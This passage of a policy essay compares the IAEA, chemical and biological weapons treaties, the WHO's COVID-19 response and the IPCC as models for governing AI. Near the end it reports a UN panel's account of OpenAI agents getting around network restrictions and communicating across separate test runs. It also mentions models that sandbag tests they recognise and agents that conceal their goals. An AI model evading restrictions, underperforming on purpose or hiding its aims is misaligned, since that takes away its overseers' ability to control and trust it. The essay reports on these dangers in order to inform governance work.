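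After its finding of June 2025, the board had to report Iran to the Security Council. It delayed the referral three times, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), then approved it on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Since Russia and China can veto any sanctions, Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). The Council had restored its older sanctions in 2025, but China does not recognise them. Its representative told the Council that the resolution behind the 2015 deal had expired in October 2025, according to a United Nations transcript.

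*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr in the three months before the board's November meeting. The agency believes that more than 200 kg of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent is still at one site, but it cannot check. According to the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, the agency has never learned exactly where the Isfahan plant is. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* quotes the agency's November report, which said it could not conclude that Iran had diverted nothing. This does not prove that Iran has diverted any of the uranium.

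Iran offers to readmit inspectors only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) reports that Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said on 29 November that the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the attacks. However, Grossi has told the agency's board that any armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates the principles of the UN Charter.

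The monitoring worked fairly well while inspectors had access. They could state the size of the stock to a tenth of a kilogram, and UN News (2026) reports that they put seals on it during their last visit. Iran was punished heavily, but by two governments that used force without the Council's authority. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants. It also interrupted the inspections, and Iran has kept inspectors away from the uranium since. The agency aims to check highly enriched uranium monthly, but it has now been unable to check Iran's for about seventeen months.

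### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, comes closer than the Non-Proliferation Treaty to what an AI agreement would need, because it binds strong countries as well as weak ones. That treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons and does not oblige them to accept inspections. The chemical convention requires every member to declare its stocks and destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch.

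Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, more than 90% of it Russian or American. The United States destroyed the last of this stockpile in July 2023. Rival powers can therefore let inspectors into secret military sites, at least for weapons they no longer much want. But a government that wants to keep a weapon can still choose not to declare it. Britain accused Russia of using an undeclared nerve agent to poison a former spy in Salisbury in 2018.

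Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, which other countries helped to remove and destroy, but it did not declare everything. In April 2017 another sarin attack killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government. That October and November, Russia vetoed resolutions to renew the investigators' mandate, and their work ended.

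No country has a veto in the OPCW. In 2018 its members voted to let its staff identify those responsible for chemical attacks, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. Wasil notes that Russia blocked stronger action in the Security Council. He adds that in 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chemical weapons in Ukraine. Russia has lost its seat on the OPCW's council and the United States has imposed sanctions, but the OPCW had opened no official investigation when Wasil wrote in November 2024.

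The Biological Weapons Convention has banned such weapons since 1975, but it has no agency to inspect members for compliance. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The Soviet Union helped sponsor the convention and then secretly expanded its own programme, eventually employing tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Western governments could not prove otherwise. They learned the programme's true size only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

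Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection system for the convention, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of its drug companies and defence research. AI developers would raise the same objection about trade secrets. Biology is hard to inspect because a laboratory can use the same equipment for vaccines and weapons. Still, the Soviet programme was so large that even modest inspections might have made it harder to hide. The scientist's defection is also a good argument for the asylum and whistleblower clauses in the AI draft.

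### How many failures the world could afford

Wasil concludes that inspectors give governments valuable information but that punishing violations depends on the great powers. He expects countries to keep such agreements for long periods and then strain or break them. He thinks this would be acceptable because an AI agreement only has to last long enough, perhaps 10 or 50 years, for researchers to learn how to build advanced AI safely.

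Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, wrote during the bombing of Iran in June 2025 that an IAEA for AI would need access to the largest data centres and a reputation for sticking to the facts. The real IAEA largely has comparable access to nuclear sites and such a reputation, and he observed that hardly anyone doubted its main conclusions about Iran. Even so, it could not prevent the war. He still wants an AI version because most governments want to avoid rogue AI and AI-designed biological weapons, and inspections would assure them that their rivals were taking basic precautions.

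Watson's Hudson Institute commentary, quoted earlier, was much harsher and treated reliance on such an agency as hopeless. The nuclear record as a whole does not support that view. Only one country, North Korea, has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state and gone on to build a bomb, while India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. But Watson was writing about a danger where even one failure might be too many. Scher and colleagues agree about the danger and say that nobody can be allowed to build a superintelligence even once. By that standard, the IAEA's success rate would not be good enough.

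The model therefore looks best suited to the dangers in between, where a breach is serious but survivable. An agency that caught most companies neglecting their security, or most governments hiding large training runs, would be worth having even if it missed a few.

### Which failures data centres would repeat

Iraq before 1991 is the obvious example of inspectors missing hidden sites. How far it applies to AI depends on the size of the data centre. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 100,000 H100 chips to be easy to find and clusters of 10,000 to be fairly easy. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think finding those below 100 may be quite difficult. Brundage similarly thinks an agency could keep track of the ten largest data centres but would struggle with the top hundred or thousand.

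A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s, working at the speed assumed earlier, could reach the banned level of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days. A cheat would gain little from this, because Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level they consider dangerous. A run a hundred times as large would take the same cluster more than three years. But as developers find more efficient methods, the computing needed for a given level of ability has been falling by about two thirds a year. After three more years at that pace, the same cluster could match the result of the three-year run in about six weeks. The draft therefore also bans some AI research, although Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea.

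Because so few factories make advanced chips, an agency could count new ones before anyone could hide them, an advantage that the inspectors who went to Iraq did not have. It would still have to find the chips that companies have already bought, and the draft relies on police, sales records and intelligence services for that. A false declaration like North Korea's would also be harder to catch in AI, because a data centre keeps no physical residue of a forbidden training run. Inspectors would depend on records, which skilled software engineers might falsify.

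Monthly checks like the IAEA's would be frequent enough to catch a training run that lasts for months, but too infrequent for some other dangers, such as someone copying a finished model. Brundage warns that some critical changes in AI could take hours or even seconds. A company might, for example, switch off a safety feature that was slowing down its automated research. He suggests that trustworthy AI auditors could watch for such changes, though nobody yet knows how well this would work.

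Inspectors might also have to monitor what finished models are doing. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that running existing models could do much to advance superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. Less than a year later, employees of the frontier companies were asking the US government to prepare for automated AI research. If models can do much of that research, an agency must distinguish a data centre serving ordinary customers from one being used to design the next model. Scher and colleagues warned that checking this could become impossible if governments waited too long.

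Failures to punish violations would probably recur under an AI agency, and be worse. Most of the countries the IAEA inspects are weaker than the permanent members of the Security Council, but an AI agency would mainly inspect two of those members. Inspectors cannot raise the chance of punishment in the compliance formula given earlier, so much would depend on whether a suspected country could block inspections as well as punishment. The existing agreements and the AI drafts differ greatly on whether it could block inspections.

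| Agreement | Who decides on a visit to a suspected site | Could the United States or China stop a visit to its own territory? |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | The agency asks for a special inspection, and the country can refuse and face a report to the Security Council | Yes, since both may keep nuclear weapons and choose which civilian sites to offer |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | The visit goes ahead unless three quarters of the council votes against it | Not by the rules |
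| Scher and colleagues' AI agreement | The United States and China must both agree | Yes |
| Companion AI treaty | A majority of the 15 council members | Not by its vote, but it could object to particular inspectors |

The chemical convention has the strongest rule, and both the United States and China accepted it. But in its first 25 years no member requested a challenge inspection, even when governments publicly accused one another of cheating. A government that requests one may be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing, and may face a request in return. Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on the convention but reversed the rule, so that a single objection prevents a visit. Their version may be easier for the United States and China to sign, but it would be least useful in the cases that worry them most.

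The agreement would still have some value if countries could veto inspections. If China refused a visit to a suspicious building, the United States would at least know about the refusal and could resume its own training runs in response. This may be the only punishment that equally powerful countries can threaten each other with.

The threat could also destroy an agreement that both countries were keeping. If inspectors visited every site they asked to see in China and found nothing, the US government would have to believe them for the agreement to survive, even if its own intelligence services disagreed and its companies were eager to start training again. In March 2003 the US government did not believe a correct report from competent inspectors on Iraq, a much weaker country.

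## The World Health Organization and the problem of raising the alarm

A body that collects incident reports and issues warnings needs much less power than an inspectorate. Several AI proposals include such a reporting body, and all four outside speakers at the Security Council in September 2026 wanted better information about AI incidents. The World Health Organization (WHO), a UN agency founded in 1948, already does this work for infectious disease. It gets most of its information from governments, which may be embarrassed by an outbreak. An AI body would similarly depend on reports from companies whose systems had gone wrong.

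### What governments must report

The rules for reporting outbreaks are in the International Health Regulations. Governments had been negotiating a revision for about a decade when SARS, a new coronavirus disease, reached 29 countries and territories in 2003 and killed 774 people. The outbreak helped them finish the revision, which they adopted in 2005. It has bound almost every country since 2007.

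The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021), the report of an inquiry that the WHO's members requested, describes how governments must report outbreaks to the WHO. A government has 48 hours to assess an urgent outbreak. It must then tell the WHO within 24 hours if the outbreak meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it could well spread abroad, or it could lead other countries to restrict travel or trade.

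The WHO's highest alert is a "public health emergency of international concern". The director-general decides whether to declare one after consulting a committee of outside experts, to whom the affected country can present its case. The declaration comes with advice that governments are not required to follow.

If a government keeps quiet, the WHO can use news and other unofficial reports, ask the government to confirm them and offer to help investigate. If the government refuses the offer and the risk is great enough, the WHO may share what it knows with other countries. It cannot fine anyone, and its experts cannot enter a country without permission.

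### From 31 December 2019 to 30 January 2020

The first month of COVID-19 tested how these rules worked with a powerful country. The Associated Press's *China significantly delayed releasing coronavirus info* (2020) drew on recordings of internal WHO meetings, Chinese documents and dozens of interviews. The table combines its findings with the panel's chronology.

| Date | In China | At the WHO |
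|---|---|---|
| 31 December | Wuhan's health commission announces 27 cases of unexplained pneumonia. | Staff learn of the outbreak from a disease-tracking website, an email from health officials in Taiwan and the Wuhan announcement. |
| 1–3 January | A laboratory in Wuhan decodes nearly all of the virus's genome. The national government reports 44 cases to the WHO and secretly forbids laboratories to publish without permission. | Staff ask for more information on 1 January and for formal verification on 3 January. |
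| 5 January | A Shanghai laboratory warns the government that the virus is probably infectious. | The WHO alerts all governments, but says there is no evidence of significant spread between people. |
| 11–12 January | The Shanghai laboratory publishes the genome. Officials temporarily close it the next day, and state laboratories publish their own versions. | Staff are still asking for detailed data on patients. |
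| 13–14 January | Officials privately order the country to prepare for a pandemic. In public they call sustained spread between people unlikely. | The WHO announces a case in Thailand. One of its experts says limited spread between people is possible, but hours later the WHO tweets that Chinese investigators have found no clear evidence of it. |
| 20–23 January | A government expert confirms spread between people, and the authorities lock down Wuhan. | A small team visits Wuhan. The emergency committee meets and cannot agree. |
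| 28–30 January | President Xi Jinping meets the WHO's director-general, and China agrees to admit an international team. | The director-general declares an emergency on 30 January. |

None of the WHO's first three sources was a report from the Chinese national government. Three state laboratories had the virus's full genome by 5 January, a week before the government released it, and about 600 people caught the virus during that week. A scientist in Thailand had partly decoded the virus from a sick traveller by 9 January, but could not confirm what it was until the Shanghai laboratory published. Secrecy was only part of the reason for the delay, because some researchers wanted to publish first and others wanted to be sure, since Chinese scientists had wrongly blamed SARS on the bacterium chlamydia in 2003.

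The WHO's staff were much unhappier with China's government than they sounded in public. Maria Van Kerkhove, a WHO epidemiologist, told a meeting that they were "going on very minimal information". Gauden Galea, the WHO's representative in China, complained that the government gave them news only 15 minutes before state television broadcast it. In public, the WHO thanked China for sharing the virus's genome "immediately" and called its commitment to transparency "very impressive, and beyond words".

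The recordings suggest that officials were praising the government to get more data out of it and not, as President Trump alleged, helping it to hide the outbreak. The praise may have helped to get the international team into China. But other governments heard only the praise and not what officials said in the private meetings.

The WHO had been tougher on a weaker country. Four months earlier, it had publicly rebuked Tanzania for giving too few details about a suspected Ebola outbreak. In January, its head of emergencies, Michael Ryan, reminded colleagues of this and said, "We have to be consistent." The WHO still treated the two countries differently, so it did badly on impartiality, even if its staff had a sensible reason for being polite to the stronger one.

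The missing data also affected the emergency committee, which met on 22 and 23 January. Its chair, Didier Houssin, said in Down To Earth's *Neither severity, source nor extent of virus' transmission completely known yet* (2020) that half the members wanted a declaration because cases were rising. The others thought it was too early because there were few cases outside China and they approved of the Chinese authorities' response. WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2020) reports that several members also disliked the "restrictive and binary nature" of the decision, which allowed them to recommend only the highest alert or none. When the committee met again a week later, there were 98 cases in 18 countries outside China, and it recommended the declaration.

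### The lost month

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January, so the disagreement caused an eight-day delay. It also thought the WHO could have told governments to assume that the virus was spreading between people, as respiratory viruses often do, instead of waiting for proof. In its summary, the panel called the alert system "too slow — and too meek".

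Governments wasted more time than the WHO did. The committee said on 30 January that strong measures could still stop the virus, but most countries did little until March, when their hospitals were filling up. The panel called February 2020 "a lost month". Raising the alarm eight days earlier might therefore have changed little in most places. It would have been more useful to the minority of governments that acted early, and the panel found that they fared much better.

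None of the preparedness rankings the panel examined predicted how well countries did. The United States had the highest overall score on the Global Health Security Index, an academic ranking. If an AI agency scored companies on their written safety plans, those scores could also fail to predict how well the companies perform.

### Late alarms and false alarms

The WHO had been slow to raise the alarm before. Guinea reported an Ebola outbreak in March 2014, and the medical charity Doctors Without Borders said in June that the epidemic was out of control. The WHO declared an emergency only on 8 August. Nearly 1,000 people had died by then, and the toll eventually passed 11,000. Leaked documents later showed that senior officials had feared a declaration would anger the affected countries and damage their economies. During a later Ebola outbreak in Congo, the WHO's expert committee declined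 three times to recommend a declaration before agreeing in July 2019, the Associated Press reported in *Ebola outbreak in Congo declared a global health emergency*.

Officials also had reason to fear raising a false alarm. In 2009 the WHO declared swine flu a pandemic. The disease turned out milder than many had expected, and some European politicians accused the WHO of exaggerating the danger under the influence of drug companies.

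A simple rule describes the choice. Sounding the alarm is worthwhile if

p × L > C

Suppose a timely alarm would prevent 50 times as much harm as sounding it would cause. Officials should then sound the alarm whenever the chance that the danger is real is above 2 per cent, which means that most of their alarms could be false and still be justified. But officials get blamed for false alarms, and the people saved by a true one may never know it, so officials are likely to wait until they think the danger is much more probable than that. Frequent false alarms also reduce the harm that later alarms can prevent, because governments stop listening.

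Declaring an emergency does not by itself stop an outbreak. In May 2026 the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency over a new Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo (CNA, *Ebola and hantavirus outbreaks sign of our 'dangerous' times*, 2026). The WHO (2026) reported more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths by 17 November.

### Why smallpox was easier

The WHO's greatest success was the eradication of smallpox, which killed about three in ten of the people who caught it. The WHO stepped up its campaign in 1967, when there were still an estimated 10 to 15 million cases a year. Governments were reporting only about one case in a hundred, so health workers searched for cases themselves and vaccinated the people around each one. In India they offered cash rewards for reports. The last natural infection was in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared the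 disease eradicated in 1980. An American ran the campaign and the Soviet Union gave more than a billion doses of vaccine, so the Cold War did not prevent cooperation on a goal both countries shared.

Smallpox was an unusually good target for eradication, with an easily recognised rash, no animal host and an effective vaccine. Countries that reported it also got help, whereas a country that reports a new virus today may have its flights cancelled. In November 2021, South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19, and dozens of governments restricted travel from southern Africa within days.

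AI incidents resemble Omicron more than smallpox. A company that admits its model has attacked someone may lose customers and face lawsuits, and a model that deceives its developers may leave no sign outside the company.

### Dues and gifts

The WHO is funded mainly by members' dues and voluntary contributions. The dues are fixed, set mainly by the size of each member's economy, and the WHO can spend them where it sees a need. The voluntary contributions come from governments and foundations, which usually earmark them for work they have chosen. Before it left, the United States paid on average $111 million a year in dues and about $570 million in voluntary contributions, according to The Independent's *US completes withdrawal from World Health Organization*, so about five sixths of what it paid was voluntary.

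A donor can stop a gift without breaking any rule, so an agency that depends on gifts has a reason not to offend donors. It may also have plenty of money for one disease and too little for a new one. The panel called reliance on gifts a major risk to the WHO's independence and recommended that dues cover two thirds of the basic budget. In 2022 the members agreed to raise dues gradually to half of that budget.

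In January 2020, however, the WHO deferred to China because China had the data, not because of money. The United States was the WHO's biggest donor, and China gave far less. Larger dues would have made the WHO less dependent on donors, but it would still have relied on the country with the outbreak for data.

The American departure has shown how vulnerable the WHO's budget was. The United States had provided about 18 per cent of the agency's funding, and the WHO planned to cut around a quarter of its staff by mid-2026, according to Prothom Alo's *US withdraws from the World Health Organization*. 林 (2026) reported in *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* that the WHO cut its budget for 2026 and 2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. China promised an extra $500 million over five years in May 2025, but 17 months later there was no trace of a payment. China now pays the most in fixed dues, though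 its voluntary contributions remained low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026).

### What governments changed after COVID-19

The panel wanted the WHO to be able to publish information about outbreaks without a government's approval and to investigate them at short notice, with visas arranged in advance. Members have agreed to much less.

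WHO member states amended the International Health Regulations in 2024, and the new text has applied since September 2025. It adds a "pandemic emergency", a level above the existing alarm, but not a milder warning that might have helped the divided committee in 2020. WHO experts still need permission to enter a country. The United States rejected the amendments.

Members also adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but almost seven years after the outbreak it still binds no country, because none can sign it until members finish an annex on sharing dangerous viruses and bacteria. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data, and in return would get fair access to the vaccines and treatments that companies develop from them. Richer countries want users to be able to download the genetic data anonymously, according to the Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO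 member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Poorer countries would then have no way to hold a company to its obligations. Negotiators needed more time in May 2026 and now hope to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

The bargain has a close parallel in AI. Countries that use frontier models could report the models' failures, but they may ask what they will get in return if American and Chinese companies use the reports to improve their products.

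In October 2026, 153 countries backed a UN declaration on pandemics, while the United States, Israel and Argentina opposed it, according to Arete News' *U.N. adopts pandemic declaration as global health divisions deepen* (2026).

The American withdrawal from the WHO is legally unsettled. Trump gave notice in January 2025, complaining that the WHO had mishandled COVID-19 and could not show that it was independent of its members' political influence. His administration considers the withdrawal final as of 22 January 2026. NPR's *The U.S. says its divorce from WHO is final on Jan. 22* (2026) explains that the WHO's constitution has no exit clause, but that the United States reserved a right to leave when it joined in 1948, on condition that it paid what it owed. It owed between $260 million and $280 million and refused to pay. In May 2026 the WHO had still not confirmed the withdrawal, and diplomats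 broadly preferred to leave the question open.

A US withdrawal does not prevent the WHO from learning about an Ebola outbreak in Congo, but it would deprive an AI reporting body of information about most of the companies it was created to monitor.

### Could the WHO have done more?

Defenders of the WHO usually say that it did what its members allowed. They had refused it the power to investigate outbreaks and publish its findings immediately. Several experts told the Associated Press that a more confrontational WHO might have received no information at all. This fits Keohane's view that international organisations often behave badly because they are weak.

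The defence explains why the WHO knew so little in January 2020, but it accounts less well for what the WHO said, since no rule obliged it to praise China. In 2003, when the WHO had fewer formal powers, its director-general, Gro Harlem Brundtland, publicly criticised China's secrecy about SARS and advised travellers to avoid Hong Kong and the province of Guangdong. The WHO also made scientific mistakes that had little to do with its powers. At one point it advised people against wearing masks, and it officially dropped its claim that COVID-19 was not airborne only in 2024.

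### What an AI reporting body would need

An AI body would first need sources other than the developer. The WHO's sources included journalists, officials in Taiwan and a laboratory in Thailand that could test a patient itself, but an AI developer may hold the only record of what its agents did. The body should take reports from victims, employees and the companies that rent out computing power, and be able to demand the developer's logs.

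An AI body would also need the right to publish without anyone's consent. Some secrecy would still be reasonable, because a report that describes a security weakness could help hackers exploit it. Software researchers commonly give a company a fixed time to repair a fault before they publish, and the body could do the same.

Several levels of alarm, each with a response agreed in advance, would be better than one. A low-level warning might require developers to search their own logs for similar behaviour, and a high-level one might require them to suspend a model. Companies would have to report faster than governments report disease, because the International Health Regulations allow up to three days to assess and report an event, and an AI agent could finish an attack long before then.

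Companies will still hide incidents if reporting hurts them more than staying silent. The WHO cannot penalise concealment, but a law could set a lower penalty for companies that report promptly and a much higher one for those that conceal an attack.

The American and Chinese governments could impose most of these duties on their own companies without a treaty. But if the companies reported only to their governments, the international body would have the same problem the WHO had in January 2020, when laboratories in China had the facts but were not allowed to publish them. The companies would have to report directly to the international body at the same time as they reported to their governments, and both governments would have to agree to that before they knew what the reports would contain.

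## Expert panels on climate and on AI

An expert panel needs even less power than the WHO, because it works mainly from research that anyone can read. Scientists only report to governments, which still make the decisions, so this is the weakest form of delegation and the easiest to obtain. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has done this for climate change since 1988. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which published its first report in July 2026, resembles the IPCC in many ways, but its reports do not need government approval as the IPCC's do.

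### How the climate panel writes a report

The IPCC's members are governments, and it assesses published science but does no research of its own. Before each assessment, the governments agree on an outline. They and scientific organisations then nominate authors, who work unpaid. A bureau of scientists elected by the governments chooses among the nominees, considering region and gender as well as expertise. For the current assessment, it chose 664 people from 3,771 nominees.

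Outside experts comment on the first draft of an IPCC report, and experts and governments comment on the second. The authors have to answer every comment, and the IPCC publishes the answers. The 2021 volume on the physical science had 234 authors and received about 78,000 comments.

Government delegates then meet the authors to approve the summary for policymakers line by line. This often takes a week or more, because a sentence stays in only if no government objects to it. The authors can refuse a change that contradicts the chapters behind the summary. Delegates cannot rewrite those chapters, but they can keep material out of the summary, which is the part ministers are most likely to read. In 2014 some delegates objected to charts that grouped countries by income and showed whose emissions had grown fastest, and the charts were dropped from the summary but stayed in the full report.

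This procedure makes the findings harder to disown. In 2021 every member government, including oil exporters such as Saudi Arabia, approved the statement that it is "unequivocal" that humans have warmed the planet. But approval does not guarantee later support. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming, and two months later, at the UN climate talks, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the same report.

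### Accuracy, an error and too much caution

The IPCC's temperature forecasts have held up well. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections, including those in the IPCC's first four assessments, with the warming that followed. Ten matched, and 14 did after the researchers allowed for differences between the assumed and actual levels of greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate. The second comparison is fairer, because a climate model cannot predict how much coal people will burn.

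The IPCC's best-known mistake was in its 2007 volume on the effects of climate change, which gave a very high likelihood that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 or sooner. The glaciers were too thick to melt that fast. The volume took the date from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had relied on a magazine article quoting one scientist. Reviewers queried the passage, but it stayed in. When an Indian government paper contradicted the claim in 2009, the IPCC's chairman called the paper "voodoo science". The IPCC expressed regret in January 2010.

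The UN and the IPCC then asked the InterAcademy Council, which represented national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. In August 2010 the council reported that the process had been successful overall but that authors had not always followed the rules on unreviewed sources. In one summary, they had also expressed high confidence in statements supported by little evidence. The council recommended stronger review editors, an executive committee and a conflict-of-interest policy, which the IPCC had lacked for more than twenty years. The IPCC adopted most of this advice.

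A more serious criticism is that the IPCC tends to understate the danger. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues made this case in *Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?* (2013). They cited studies showing that the IPCC had underestimated some effects of warming more often than it had overestimated them, and blamed scientists' habits of restraint. Understating a danger makes a scientist look careful and avoids the embarrassment of predicting a disaster that never comes. The need for consensus probably adds to this, because experts usually disagree about the most alarming estimates. In 2007 the IPCC projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, but left out the possibility that ice sheets would flow into the sea faster in future, because its scientists thought they knew too little to estimate it.

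The paper does not prove a general rule, because it rests on selected cases and the IPCC's glacier error overstated the danger. But an AI panel has more reason than the IPCC to worry about understating risks. Experts agree much less about loss of control over AI than about warming, so a report limited to points of agreement could leave out the risks that most need attention.

### Thirty-five years of advice

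An IPCC assessment usually takes five to seven years. The first appeared in 1990 and helped bring about the UN climate treaty of 1992. The 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming led many governments and companies to adopt net-zero emissions targets. Even so, global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were about two thirds higher in 2024 than in 1990.

The IPCC is hardly to blame for this, since it has no power over emissions. Governments mostly accepted its findings, but a country that cuts emissions pays the whole cost and shares the benefit with everyone else, and better science could not change that. The AI race between the United States and China creates a similar problem. A panel can help governments understand the danger, but it can do little if they already understand it and still expect to gain by racing.

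### Forty experts and two votes against

The UN General Assembly decided in 2024 to create an AI panel and set its rules in August 2025, in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Members serve for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. They must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could affect their judgement. They publish one report a year and shorter briefs on subjects they choose, but they may not deal with military AI.

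The Assembly adopted these rules without a vote. The UN received more than 2,600 applications, which two UN agencies and the UN's digital technology office reviewed, and Secretary-General Guterres proposed a list of forty names. The Assembly voted on the list six months after adopting the rules. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the United States objected and asked for a recorded vote, and only it and Paraguay voted against the list. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The Ukrainian delegate objected to the Russian candidate because of his links with a state-owned bank, but the Assembly voted on the whole list at once, so Ukraine could not reject him without also rejecting the other 39.

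The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, said the US would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence (Associated Press, *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*, 2026). This objection is weak because the panel has no authority over AI. Her complaint that the UN had chosen the members in a "non-transparent way" is more reasonable, because trust in an advisory panel depends heavily on who the advisers are. Britain voted in favour but asked the members to publish their rules for handling evidence and disagreements.

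China and the United States, which host nearly all frontier developers, have two members each, the most the rules allow. Together they supply only four of the forty experts, so the panel is more representative of the world's users of AI than of its builders.

### A report in July and a warning in September

The members first met in March 2026 and finished their preliminary report in about three months, after one three-day meeting and more than 60 online ones. The report's main theme is the "evidence dilemma", the risk that proof of a danger comes too late to act on. Some models make the dilemma worse because they can recognise a test and could deliberately do badly on it to hide a dangerous ability.

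The United Nations report acknowledges gaps in the research. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by roughly 15 per cent relative to others, while Danish data showed almost no effect. Governments and companies use more than 40 types of rule, code and standard for AI, but rarely measure whether these work.

Maria Ressa, one of the panel's two chairs, told reporters that the members had been deliberately cautious and had included only findings with broad scientific support, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). She also said no expert could promise that the most advanced systems would do as people told them, a less timid statement than Brysse and colleagues might have expected from such a cautious panel.

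The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was blunter about the attack on Hugging Face. Its *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* describes how OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions between May and July and communicated across test runs meant to be separate. No human directed the individual steps. The panel based its account on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an investigation by the evaluation group METR and other research.

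The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio said researchers had long warned of three conditions that could lead to it: a goal the system's makers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now come together in a real system. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) says the immediate lesson was about neglected cybersecurity, but the graver worry was that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. The panel gave no probability of a severe loss of control, though its press release said that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling".

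Governments would probably not have approved that sentence in a line-by-line review. The panel published the brief on 21 September, about two months after the attack, and Bengio spoke to the Security Council two days later. The IPCC could not have worked so fast. Working at this speed meant less checking, and the panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version". The panel had no power to demand OpenAI's logs, so it relied on what the companies and METR were willing to publish.

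### The other report that Bengio led

Bengio had already chaired a similar project. Governments at Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023 commissioned what became the *International AI Safety Report*, and he published an interim version in May 2024. Full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026, each with about a hundred expert contributors. About 30 countries nominated advisers, who commented on drafts, but Bengio and the writers made the final decisions. The British government provided the secretariat.

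The UN panel worked quickly once it met, but its first report came almost two years after governments decided to create the panel. The earlier project produced its interim report in about six months. It could start quickly because Britain alone paid for it and nobody had to negotiate forty appointments. That also made it more dependent on Britain, which was promoting its own AI safety institute at the time.

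| | Climate panel | UN panel on AI | *International AI Safety Report* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | Governments nominate them and an elected bureau selects them | The Secretary-General proposes them and the General Assembly appoints them | The chair selects writers, and governments nominate advisers |
| Who has the last word | Governments on the summary, authors on the chapters | The members | The chair and writers |
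| Time between main reports | Usually five to seven years | One year | About one year |
| Main support | Voluntary payments by governments | UN staff, and gifts from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund | The British government |

The two AI reports overlap a good deal. The UN report cites the earlier one for the "evidence dilemma". *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that both found gaps in how companies measure and reduce risks before releasing a system. The UN panel's advantage is mainly political. A minister in Nairobi or Jakarta may be more willing to accept advice from experts her own government helped appoint than from a project run in London. The UN panel also covers more topics, including schools, farming and jobs, which leaves less space for any one danger.

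### Whether governments should approve the text

Governments disagreed about how much control to keep over the new panel. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and play a larger part in nominating experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for political influence.

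Oweke sees merit on both sides. Governments use scientific advice when they think it takes account of their needs and circumstances, but scientists lose credibility when governments interfere. The IPCC deals with this by having governments help to set the questions and approve the summary, while experts judge the evidence. This process is slow, and approval has become harder as climate change has become more political.

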